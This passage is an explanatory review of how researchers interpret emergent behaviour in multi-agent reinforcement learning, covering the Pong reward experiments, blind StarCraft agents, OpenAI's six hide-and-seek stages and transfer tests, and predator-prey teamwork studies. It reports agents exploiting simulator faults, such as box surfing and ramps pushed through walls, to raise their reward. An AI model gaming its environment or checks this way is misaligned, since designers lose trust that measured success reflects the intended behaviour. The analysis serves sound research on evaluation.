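# Describing and interpreting emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

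## What researchers record when learning agents interact

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. An agent can be a paddle in a video game, a simulated robot or a program that sets prices. Researchers write the rules of the environment and decide what earns reward, and a learning algorithm finds the behaviour by trial and error. The agents often settle into regular patterns that nobody programmed or directly rewarded, which researchers call emergent behaviour. Researchers record what the agents do and try to work out from this what they have learned.

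### Pong with one number changed

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two agents to play Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles knock a ball across a screen. Each agent received only the screen images and could move up, move down, stand still or fire, which serves the ball. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this study among the earliest to put agents with deep neural networks into a shared environment.

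The Pong experiments differed only in ρ, the reward for scoring, which ranged from +1 to −1. A player who let the ball past always received −1. At ρ = +1 the game is ordinary Pong, and one player's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1 both players receive −1 whenever either one misses the ball, so the best they can do is keep it in play.

To describe the result the authors counted three things: how often the paddles hit the ball per point, how often the ball hit a wall per paddle hit, and how many frames passed before somebody served. The preprint of the study, by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has these averages over ten test games, with the spread after the ± sign:

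| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 114 ± 40 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 148 ± 41 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 276 ± 39 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 408 ± 101 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 433 ± 99 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 592 ± 302 |
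| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 393 ± 139 |

Competing agents exchanged about seven hits per point, many of them angled off the walls, while cooperating agents exchanged hundreds and almost never hit the ball against a wall. The average rally lengthened abruptly, from six hits at ρ = −0.5 to more than four hundred at ρ = −0.75. Rally length also varied very widely there, because the agents only sometimes reached a rally that could go on forever, with both paddles at the upper edge of the screen passing the ball back and forth horizontally. An average of 655 hits therefore combines endless rallies with ordinary ones.

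The position at the edge has an explanation that the counts alone would never suggest. The agents took a small share of their actions at random, and a paddle at the edge can stray in only one direction. So the paddles had adapted, though partly to a feature of the training and testing procedure. (Without the random actions, the edge would lose this particular advantage.)

Serving times should be compared with how long an agent would take to serve by accident. In the test games, 1% of actions were random, and one action in four is "fire", so an agent that never chooses to serve will still serve about once in 400 frames. This figure is a null model, meaning the value a measure would take if the claimed behaviour were absent. For every ρ at or below zero, serving times are around 400 frames or longer. These agents had stopped choosing to serve, which was sensible because no exchange could earn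 them any reward.

The 2017 version added a control because lowering ρ changes the size of the rewards as well as the incentive to compete. Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong in every version of the game. The agents still kept up long cooperative rallies and avoided serving.

### How the agents learn

An episode is one full run of a task, such as a game of Pong played until one player has 21 points. A trajectory is the time-ordered record of the states, observations and actions in an episode. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in the episode, though algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

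The Pong agents used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it has received a reward r and landed in a new state s′, and it shifts the old estimate towards what it has just found:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

α sets the size of the shift, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. In a small environment, the estimates fit in a table. Pong has too many possible screens for that, so a neural network called a deep Q-network approximates the table. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

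An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one, so it also explores by sometimes acting at random. In the Pong study, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million time steps and stayed at 5% for the rest of the 12.5 million steps. After each stage of training, the researchers paused learning and measured how the networks played. A trained policy tested with learning switched off is called a frozen policy. Freezing it keeps its behaviour from changing during measurement.

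Training also depends on random numbers, which are generated from a starting number called the seed. A training run is one complete training from one seed, and a second run can end in different behaviour. The ten seeds in the Pong study varied the test games, so the table shows the spread between games, not what a second training run at ρ = −0.75 would have produced. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, a study of simulated predators and prey, Atif and Atif (2026) instead trained agents in every main condition from ten seeds and counted a difference in coordination only if it went the same way in at least eight.

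Each Pong paddle had its own network and treated the other paddle as part of the environment, an approach called independent learning. It is simple, but it breaks Q-learning's assumption that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links the resulting instability to agents changing each other's environment as they update their policies at the same time. A reply that was best earlier in training may therefore become a poor one. Even so, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that independent learners often do well in practice.

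In centralised training, the learning algorithm has access to more information than any one agent does. Usually, it can use every agent's observations during training but must produce policies that each agent can run on its own afterwards. Another version, central Q-learning, keeps one table for the whole team, with a value for each joint action. For two agents with five actions each, there are 25 joint actions.

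Self-play means training an agent against or alongside current or earlier copies of itself. The Pong paper uses the term more loosely, for training against any opponent that is also learning.

What counts as good play depends on the others, and two terms from game theory make this exact. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against the fixed policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Källström, in *Multi-Agent Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's payoff first:

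| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is Row's best response either way, and by symmetry Column's too, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet both players would earn more if both cooperated, so stable behaviour is not evidence that the agents have found the best joint outcome.

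Two learners can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium, because neither has found the better reply. To check for this, researchers freeze one side and train a new opponent against it. Atif and Atif did this with predators whose play had levelled off. On their smaller grid, in the settings without a stamina limit, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the prey that had trained alongside those predators, so an opponent could still exploit the predators' play.

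### The kinds of record

Most descriptions of emergent behaviour begin with somebody watching a video. The Pong study included clips that showed both paddles at the upper edge, which nobody would have inferred from a bounce count. A clip proves that a behaviour can happen under the conditions of the recording, but it doesn't show how often, because somebody may have chosen it from hundreds or thousands of episodes. Researchers can avoid much of this selection problem by drawing episodes at random, or at least by stating how many they watched.

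A trajectory plot draws each agent's path through an episode. It keeps the order of events, so a reader can see which agent turned first, but not whether one turn caused the other. Two hunters chasing the same animal will swerve together even if they ignore each other. Atif and Atif had the same problem with a numerical measure, "move dependence", which is how much knowing one predator's move helps predict the other's in the same situation. They had planned to use it to separate coordination through moves from coordination through the environment, but dropped that interpretation because the measure rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation.

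Heat maps combine many episodes into one picture and colour each place, or each angle, by how often an agent was there. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), for example, plots the angles of pursuers at the moment of capture, with one row for each pursuit strategy. A habit that is invisible in a single chase can stand out in such a map. The map leaves out time and, if each agent has its own map, which positions the agents held at the same moment. Suppose each of two pursuers is on the left of its target half the time and on the right half the time. Their separate maps look the same whether they always take opposite sides or always take the same side, but a claim of teamwork depends on that difference.

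Event counts, such as bounces in Pong, give researchers numbers they can compare across conditions. What those numbers mean depends on how the event is defined. Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce fell during training in both competitive and cooperative Pong, but this alone doesn't show that all agents learned to play straighter. Tampuu and colleagues point out that the high early values are an artefact. The game often launches the ball at an angle, so it hits a wall once before any agent touches it, and agents early in training touch it so seldom that this one bounce dominates the ratio. The difference at the end of training is more informative, because the ratio stayed near one for competitors and approached zero for cooperators. The choice of events also depended on what the game's memory stored. The ball's speed would have been useful, but the researchers would have had to extract it from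 the images frame by frame.

Task measures include the success rate, the time to completion and the return. They are the natural way to compare learning algorithms, but they don't show how the agents succeeded. Researchers can also change the outcome of a comparison by choosing which tasks to report, even if every number is accurate. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They then reanalysed published data on four algorithms in 14 StarCraft scenarios. Across all 14, the QMIX algorithm outperformed VDN, a close relative. On a plausible-looking subset of six (two easy, two medium, two hard), the difference in performance vanished, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience.

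In competitive games, researchers also rate agents by their results against other agents. The Elo system, from chess, raises a player's rating after a win, and by more when the win was unexpected. TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain the rating is, and handles draws and matches with more than two players. A rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents, and a single number cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

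An agent's measured skill can depend heavily on the pool of opponents used to test it. Tampuu and colleagues trained one Pong agent against the game's built-in opponent, a fixed program, and another against a second learning agent. When the two played each other, the agent trained against a learner won 21 to 2 on average. They also wrote four simple programs that keep the paddle level with the ball, each with a different reaction time. The agent trained against the fixed program lost to all four, while the other agent beat three and lost to the quickest by 1.3 points. In the preprint, they say they chose Pong partly because deep Q-networks play it above human level in single-player mode. Testing the first agent only against the built-in opponent would have suggested that it could play Pong, when it had only learned to exploit a weakness in that program.

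### One record, several explanations

Different decision rules can produce the same trajectory. A clear example comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of small battles in which each learning agent controls one army unit. Winning seems to require teamwork, such as "focus fire", where several units attack one enemy together and then move to the next. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose policies received only the time step and their own identity number. These agents could not observe allies or enemies, so they could learn only what to do at each time step.

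Agents with normal observations did better overall, but the blind agents won as often in several scenarios and failed to learn a good policy in only four. The battles had so little randomness that agents could succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. Someone watching a video of a blind team would see units converge on the same enemy at the right moment, and would naturally assume they were watching each other. Ellis and colleagues built a new version of the benchmark with random teams and starting positions, and the blind policies no longer succeeded.

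Agents can also succeed together without sharing a code, so success with familiar partners accurately measures their performance but is poor evidence that they interpret signals the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents developed signals from scratch and learned to act on them correctly, although in some populations different agents interpreted the same signal differently. This mismatch did not affect their success with familiar partners, but coordination failed when they were paired with agents they had never met.

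A related problem is that agents can earn a high return without the behaviour credited for it. Atif and Atif trained pairs of predators in a grid world where one predator can catch prey alone. On the smaller grid, in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and physical limits, both predators were close to the captured prey more often than random predators would be. Joint hunting would produce this pattern, but so would two predators that each chase the nearest prey. They then replaced one partner with a random mover to test whether the trained pair gained anything beyond what its two members contributed separately. The pair did so in only two of the 24 combinations, and in neither of those when the predators always took their best move.

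On the larger grid, the predators' moves were statistically linked, partly because of a coding default. The agents had not tried most of the actions they rated highest, so many actions were tied. One common routine breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, which here was a move to the right. Predators that used this rule showed more move dependence than predators that broke ties at random in all 12 comparisons, though none of the predators coordinated by the paper's definition. The default also changed which learning method appeared better. Independent learners caught prey faster in five of six settings with it, and central learners did so in five of six without it.

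### Strategies and by-products

An adaptive strategy is behaviour that raises an agent's return because of how it responds to the situation or to other agents. The blind StarCraft agents had a high return but responded to nothing, so their strategy was not adaptive. To test whether a response raises the return, researchers intervene by changing one element, such as a partner's move or the starting position, and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. They also check whether the return falls when the agent can no longer respond.

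Misleading patterns have many causes, and it helps to sort these causes by where they arise. The four sources below are meant to help readers interpret the cases. They are not an established taxonomy, and the examples are invented.

- *Simulator flaws.* Two robots seem to guard a doorway together, but the physics engine has wedged them in the frame.
- *Network design.* Six drones turn left in unison like a flock, because all six run copies of one network that outputs "left" whenever its input is blank.
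- *Adaptation to one training partner.* A goalkeeper saves every penalty from the striker it trained with, who always shoots low and to the right, and hardly any from other strikers.
- *Selection or measurement by the researcher.* A researcher watches two hundred episodes, finds three in which the agents appear to take turns, and publishes those three.

The network design category has to include the rest of the learning program. The tie-breaking default belongs there, even though those predators used tables instead of a network. The measurement category covers the early wall-bounces in Pong, as well as messages that match what the sender does next but don't change what the receiver does.

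Different sources of error need different controls. Testing against new opponents exposed the weakness of the Pong agent that had trained against a fixed program, but a researcher with three good clips of a behaviour needs to count how often it occurs across all episodes. Repeating the training from new seeds is a good check on accidents of a single run, but it does not protect against flaws that recur in every run, as those caused by a simulator bug or a default in the code usually do.

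Strategies and by-products are also less distinct than they appear in the list. Agents in a hide-and-seek game learned "box surfing", riding on top of a box through a quirk of the simulated physics, which helped them find their opponents. This is an adaptive strategy within that simulator, and it is misleading only as evidence of what such agents would do under ordinary physics. Whether a pattern is an artefact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

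## Hide-and-seek: tracking six stages of strategy

Box surfing comes from an experiment at the AI company OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other for hundreds of millions of games. They divided the agents' behaviour into six stages, in which one team found a way to win and the other then found a way to counter it. In an "autocurriculum" like this, each team's progress creates a new problem for the other, so nobody has to design the sequence of lessons.

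### The game and its reward

The game takes place on a square floor in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The walls and rooms vary from game to game, with movable boxes and ramps scattered among them. Each team has one to three agents. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and it can grab an object close in front of it or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents receive object positions instead of camera images, and only for objects in front of them and in their line of sight.

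A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena, and no agent earns a reward during this preparation phase. At each later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. OpenAI stressed in its announcement of the study that agents had no explicit incentive to touch the objects.

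The agents learned by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training was centralised, meaning that a second network estimated future reward using information about the whole arena, including what the agents couldn't see.

All the agents shared one set of network weights, so their coordination might have depended on being copies of each other. Baker and colleagues therefore also trained agents with separate weights, which went through the same six stages but needed more experience.

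### Six stages in 458 million games

| Stage | Episodes before it appeared | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From early in training | Seekers chase the hiders, who run away |
| 2. Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide behind them |
| 3. Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in |
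| 4. Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 5. Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| 6. Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them |

The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from the study itself.

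Seekers could still climb the ramps after the hiders locked them at the edge. They learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp, step onto the box and grab it from above. The simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it can move both of them across the floor.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and for about 270 million episodes nothing contradicted them. A researcher who stopped training at 200 million would have reported four stages ending in a stable contest. The number of stages in such a study is partly a fact about how long somebody was willing to train. (The authors do think that this particular environment is unlikely to hold a seventh.)

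The episode counts are also less precise than they look. Adding them up stage by stage puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but in its measurements of training speed, the paper reports that the default setup took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the same stage. A strategy spreads through the agents' play over millions of episodes, so the count depends on how common the strategy has to be before it is considered to have emerged.

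### What object counts add to the videos

To connect the videos with measurements, Baker and colleagues logged how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents had locked. They did this separately for the preparation phase and the whole game.

That separation is useful because the seekers are frozen during preparation, so only hiders can move or lock boxes in those 96 steps. When forts appeared on video, hiders also began to move and lock boxes much more during preparation. Ramps locked during preparation are good evidence of ramp defence, and a later rise in locked boxes fits surf defence. Ramp use by seekers is harder to isolate, since both teams can move ramps once the seekers are free.

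Box surfing is even harder to identify from these counts, because a seeker can move a box a long way by riding it or by pushing it along the floor, and the counts don't record whether anyone is standing on it. The evidence for this fifth stage is therefore mostly the video and the hiders' later habit of locking spare boxes, which makes sense as a response to surfing. Once someone knew what to look for, they could have measured surfing directly, for example by counting the timesteps a seeker spends on top of a moving box.

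The locking counts also served as evidence of teamwork, since larger teams of hiders locked more boxes, with rises of 25% and 36%. A fair null model is a team whose members each lock boxes without regard to the others. That team would also lock more boxes as it grew, because more agents can do more work. The rise would be less than proportional, since the supply is limited and two hiders would sometimes go for the same box. The reported increases are compatible with both this model and a division of labour. Replacing one hider with a random mover, as Atif and Atif did with their predators, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

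### How dependable is the sequence?

The published curves show three training runs from different seeds, both individually and averaged. Three runs make a one-off accident unlikely but are too few to estimate how often training would stall before box surfing.

How far agents progressed through the sequence also depended on batch size, the amount of experience the algorithm collects before each update. Baker and colleagues measured this in chunks of ten consecutive steps. With batches of 32,000 chunks or more, agents reached ramp defence after a broadly similar number of episodes, and larger batches mainly reduced wall-clock time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, agents did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", according to OpenAI's announcement. Given how long box surfing took to appear, a missing stage may just need more training.

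Fewer stages also appeared when the researchers randomised the environment less, probably because a fixed arena lets agents get by with a memorised routine, as the blind StarCraft agents did. Simplifying the game can also make a later strategy impossible. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a small "quadrant" version with two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and one box. Its agents again learned running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. The hiders lock the only box in the doorway, so the seeker has no box to surf on.

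The closest replication is *SRL* (2023), a study of software for very large training jobs. It used the original environment settings, network design and algorithm settings, and its agents went through the same four stages up to ramp defence. *SRL* tracked this progress by counting locked ramps. Its system reached the fourth stage up to five times faster than the reported OpenAI runs, and the other software it tested could not handle the required batch of 320,000 steps. In a playground twice the size, with games of the same length, agents took almost twice as long to learn ramp defence on the same hardware. The replication is good evidence that the first four stages don't depend on OpenAI's private training system. However, it is not fully independent, because Yi Wu took part in both projects, and it doesn't extend to box surfing.

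*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), a smaller project, reports that strategies emerged much faster with a batch about one-twentieth as large. This does not contradict the finding about batch size or show how much experience the original game requires, because the replication used a different game. Its seekers earn a small reward for each frame in which they see a hider, and the episode ends as soon as they collide with one, so episodes are shorter and the seekers have a clearer goal.

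### Why reward did not show what the agents had learned

Reward measures one team against the other. Leave aside the penalty for straying, and let h be the share of the 144 steps after preparation in which every hider is out of sight. A hider's undiscounted return is then

144 × (2h − 1)

and a seeker's is the same number with the sign reversed. Suppose the hiders stay hidden 60% of the time in two very different contests, one between clumsy runners and clumsy chasers and the other between fort builders and ramp climbers. The return is 28.8 in both. A flat curve can mean that neither team is learning or that both are improving equally fast, and a falling one can mean that the hiders have become worse or that the seekers have discovered ramps.

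Ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill solve part of this problem, since they can show that today's hiders beat last week's, but they don't show why. A hider team's rating will go up both when the team first locks the ramps and when it gets quicker at locking them.

Baker and colleagues found fault with their own object counts as well. Distance moved has no direction, so a ramp that a seeker pushes to the fort and a ramp that a hider drags away from it can add the same amount. Somebody also has to choose the counts in advance, for every new environment, and nobody would have thought of counting surfed boxes before seeing one. (Recent work partly automates the watching. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a vision-language model views recordings of StarCraft agents, judges what they can do and picks their next task.)

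### Five tests of transferable skill

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" proposes transfer tests as a better measure. In these tests, the trained agents continue training on new tasks with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions. The tests measure whether experience of hide-and-seek gives the agents an advantage.

One of the two baselines started from random weights. The other was pretrained in the same kind of environment with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, such as new arrangements of boxes. According to OpenAI, agents trained this way moved objects around without any obvious purpose. Each comparison used three seeds, and the researchers reset the final layer of every pretrained network before the new training.

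*Object Counting* tests memory for objects that are out of sight. The agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind a wall, then must report how many went each way. For this task, the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. The baseline without pretraining used a frozen network with random weights. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than agents pretrained by exploration.

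In *Lock and Return*, the agent searches six rooms for a single box, locks it and goes back to where it started. To do this efficiently, it has to remember its starting point. Hide-and-seek agents performed slightly better than both baselines.

*Sequential Lock* places four boxes in three rooms that have no doors. Each room has a ramp, which the agent uses to move between rooms. The agent must lock the boxes in an order it cannot observe. Boxes can't be locked out of turn, so it has to discover the order by trial and remember which boxes it has already dealt with. Hide-and-seek agents again had a small advantage over both baselines.

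*Construction From Blueprint* tests whether an agent can put objects where they are needed. The agent has eight boxes in an open room and must place one on each of up to four marked sites. This was the third test in which hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both baselines.

*Shelter Construction* looks most like the original game. The agent has three long boxes and five cubes and must build a shelter around a fixed cylinder. Agents pretrained on hide-and-seek reached the same final reward as agents trained from random weights, but learned slightly more slowly.

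Pretraining helped in three of the five tests, but never by much. The fifth result is the hardest to reconcile with the videos, because the pretrained agents did no better at building shelters than agents without pretraining, even though they came from a game in which hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes.

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies taken from each of the six stages. Scores on the two navigation tasks, Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, improved as training went on, which they interpret as improved memory. Scores on the two building tasks bore no relation to the stage. Object Counting scores changed from stage to stage, but the changes did not last. This pattern is odd if the stages mark growing skill with objects, since fort building, ramp defence and surf defence all depend on moving and locking them. Only the navigation scores improved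 steadily, and no stage is named after navigation or memory.

### Entangled skills or forgotten ones?

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to fine-tune. On this account, a hider's ability to place a box is tied in the network to the rest of the game, such as the presence of seekers and the timing of the preparation phase, and further training cannot separate it. The agents would have done better on three of the tests by reusing general features of the scene, such as where objects are, while the other two tests would have required them to reuse whole skills.

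This is a conjecture, and the transfer scores alone can't confirm it. Later work does show that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some had evolved through a long open-ended search in which people could breed pictures, and others had learned the same picture by standard gradient descent. In the networks trained by gradient descent, the computation for one feature was split into redundant pieces and entangled with other features. This makes entanglement more plausible in general, but the result comes from tiny image networks and doesn't show that the hide-and-seek agents had the same fault.

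Forgetting is a rival explanation. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe how an agent can lose a skill early in fine-tuning, before it reaches the situations where the skill would help. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had already mastered the last two parts of a four-part task. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole task worked no better than training from scratch, because the arm forgot the later parts while learning the earlier ones. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the old behaviour in the old situations, the arm completed all four parts 80% of the time, which showed that the skill was reusable.

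Something similar could have happened in Shelter Construction. Resetting the last layer removed the agent's learned link between perception and action, so at first it wouldn't have built anything like a fort. By the time it was placing boxes sensibly again, training might have overwritten the features that once supported the skill. Forgetting can't explain the poor result in Object Counting, because the main network was frozen there. That result may mean only that hide-and-seek never required agents to count hidden boxes.

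Repeating the five tests with and without a method for retaining old behaviour would distinguish between the two explanations. If shelter building transferred well with the method, the original problem was mostly forgetting. If it didn't, entanglement or a real difference between the tasks would be more likely.

More recent findings suggest that forgetting is not inevitable. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that language models and simulated robots forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than when they learn it from labelled examples. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained robot models learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and attributes this partly to their size. The hide-and-seek network had about 1.6 million parameters and had been trained on only one game, so it resembles the robot arm more than it resembles those models.

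### When an exploit is also a strategy

Box surfing is adaptive under the simulator's rules, and it was effective enough that the hiders changed their behaviour in response. Yet Baker and colleagues list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their designers, describes other unexpected behaviours in the game. In an early version with no outer boundary, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers responded by enclosing the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the outer wall and was gone for good.

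Like ramp defence, the vanishing ramp raises the hiders' return by denying the seekers a ramp. Ramp defence uses the lock that the designers provided, while the vanishing ramp exploits a fault in how the simulator handles contact. The agents had no way to tell the lock from the fault, because using either earned the same reward and the simulator's rules were the only physics they encountered. The difference lies in what the designers wanted, which according to Dharna and colleagues was play that a human might come up with without breaking the physics.

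Box surfing is among the best evidence in the study that competition drives agents to find new strategies and counter-strategies, because the designers hadn't thought of it. It is not evidence that the agents' skills would work outside the simulator, because real physics would forbid it. Surf defence only protects against box surfing, so only the other four stages could support that second claim.

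Reactions at the time often conflated these two claims. Quanta Magazine reported that the OpenAI researchers regarded the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system could discover new tasks "in a setting with real-world rules". Box surfing, at least, relied on a rule that does not hold in the real world. A researcher could easily measure how much this matters by changing the simulator so that agents can push themselves only when they are on the ground. Training again from several seeds would then show whether the seekers find another way past locked ramps.

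### What "intentionally" and "tool use" add

Baker and colleagues write that after about 25 million episodes the hiders "intentionally modify their environment". They recorded that hiders moved and locked boxes during the preparation phase, and that seekers then saw the hiders less often. "Intentionally" adds the claim that the hiders moved the boxes in order to have cover later.

Part of that claim has support. Since rooms, walls and objects varied between games, a hider could not succeed by replaying a fixed series of movements. It had to respond to where things were, which the blind StarCraft teams could not do. But any agent for which closed gaps had usually preceded reward would also learn a habit of closing them with boxes, whether or not it represented the seekers. To test whether a hider is seeking cover or only following this habit, a researcher could place a frozen policy in a room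 that is already sealed, or one where another hider has just blocked the door. The hider should leave the spare boxes alone if it is seeking cover, but may keep stacking them if it only has the habit.

*Visual Hide and Seek*, another 2019 study, focused on this kind of question. It trained a hider with first-person vision against a seeker that followed a simple fixed rule, and used interventions to look for the causes of the behaviours that emerged. It also trained classifiers on the hider's internal features to find out which facts about the game those features encoded. Such a probe can show that the network contains information about the seeker, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the hider's choices depend on that information.

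When a seeker moves a ramp to a wall and uses it to get over, most people would call that tool use. The description is much stronger if it implies that the agent knows what a ramp is for and could apply that knowledge elsewhere. Sequential Lock comes closest to testing this, because the agent must climb ramps to leave each room. The hide-and-seek agents' small advantage there is mildly encouraging, but the task also tests memory, and it was memory that improved with training.

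The researchers were more careful about this than their vocabulary suggests. Igor Mordatch, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour looked humanlike but that it was "not actually clear" whether the agents' knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, asked whether such work imitates evolution's ability to fit agents to one niche, or the ability of humans and other animals to solve new problems. The transfer results suggest that the agents were fitted to one niche.

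*AgentGarten* (2026), a version of the game from October 2026, used pretrained AI models that already had general knowledge of ramps and walls before they played. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker searches it. Both see only first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each role reviews its attempts and adds written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games). In one game, a seeker's leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

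The report's abstract describes the contrast with millions of training episodes as a large gain in learning efficiency, but its discussion of hide-and-seek rightly cautions that the numbers don't give a direct ratio. The 2019 agents had to discover from nothing that a ramp leads upwards, whereas the 2026 agents already had the idea and only had to work out how to carry it out. The examples also come from a single recorded run.

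Claims that use words like "intentionally" are easier to test in this setting, because the agents write down what they have learned in a playbook. A researcher can delete the lesson about ramps, or replace it with a false one, and see whether the next seeker still looks for a ramp. This test is needed because a model may write down a lesson and then act for other reasons.

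## Simulated predators: does a successful hunt show teamwork?

Larger teams of hiders locked more boxes in hide-and-seek, either because they divided the work or because there were more of them. Similarly, when several simulated predators in a pursuit game catch a prey that can outrun each of them, they may be working as a team, or each may only be chasing the prey.

Two studies looked for teamwork in versions of the same predator-prey game and reached different conclusions. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, found almost no sign that predators trained together influenced each other's movements. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, concluded that their predators had learned to collaborate, with some chasing the prey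 and others blocking its escape.

### Three kinds of predator

Barton and colleagues simulated three predators chasing one prey, all represented as disks moving around a flat, bounded area. The prey can accelerate 33% faster than a predator and has a 25% higher top speed, so a predator on its own will rarely catch it. Whenever any predator touches the prey, all three predators receive the same reward and the prey receives a penalty.

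The study compared three kinds of predator:

- *Chasers* accelerate straight towards the prey and take no account of each other.
- *Spring predators* also head for the prey, but simulated springs link their positions and velocities, so each one's movement depends on its partners.
- *Learned predators* trained with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a form of centralised training in which the network that estimates an agent's future reward uses the states and actions of all the agents.

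The prey learned with MADDPG in all three conditions. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each. The researchers then switched learning off and recorded ten 2,000-step episodes for each kind of predator.

| Predators | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 |
| Learned (MADDPG) | 13.70 | 2.57 |

Barton and colleagues call these figures log-scaled, but they also write that the learned predators earned roughly ten times as much reward, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. On an ordinary scale, 13.70 is 7.4 times 1.85, which is close to their description. If the figures were natural logarithms, the ratio would be about 140,000, though the learned predators would still rank first.

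Each kind of predator also faced a different prey, which had trained against that kind of predator. The learned predators may therefore have scored high partly because their prey was worse at escaping.

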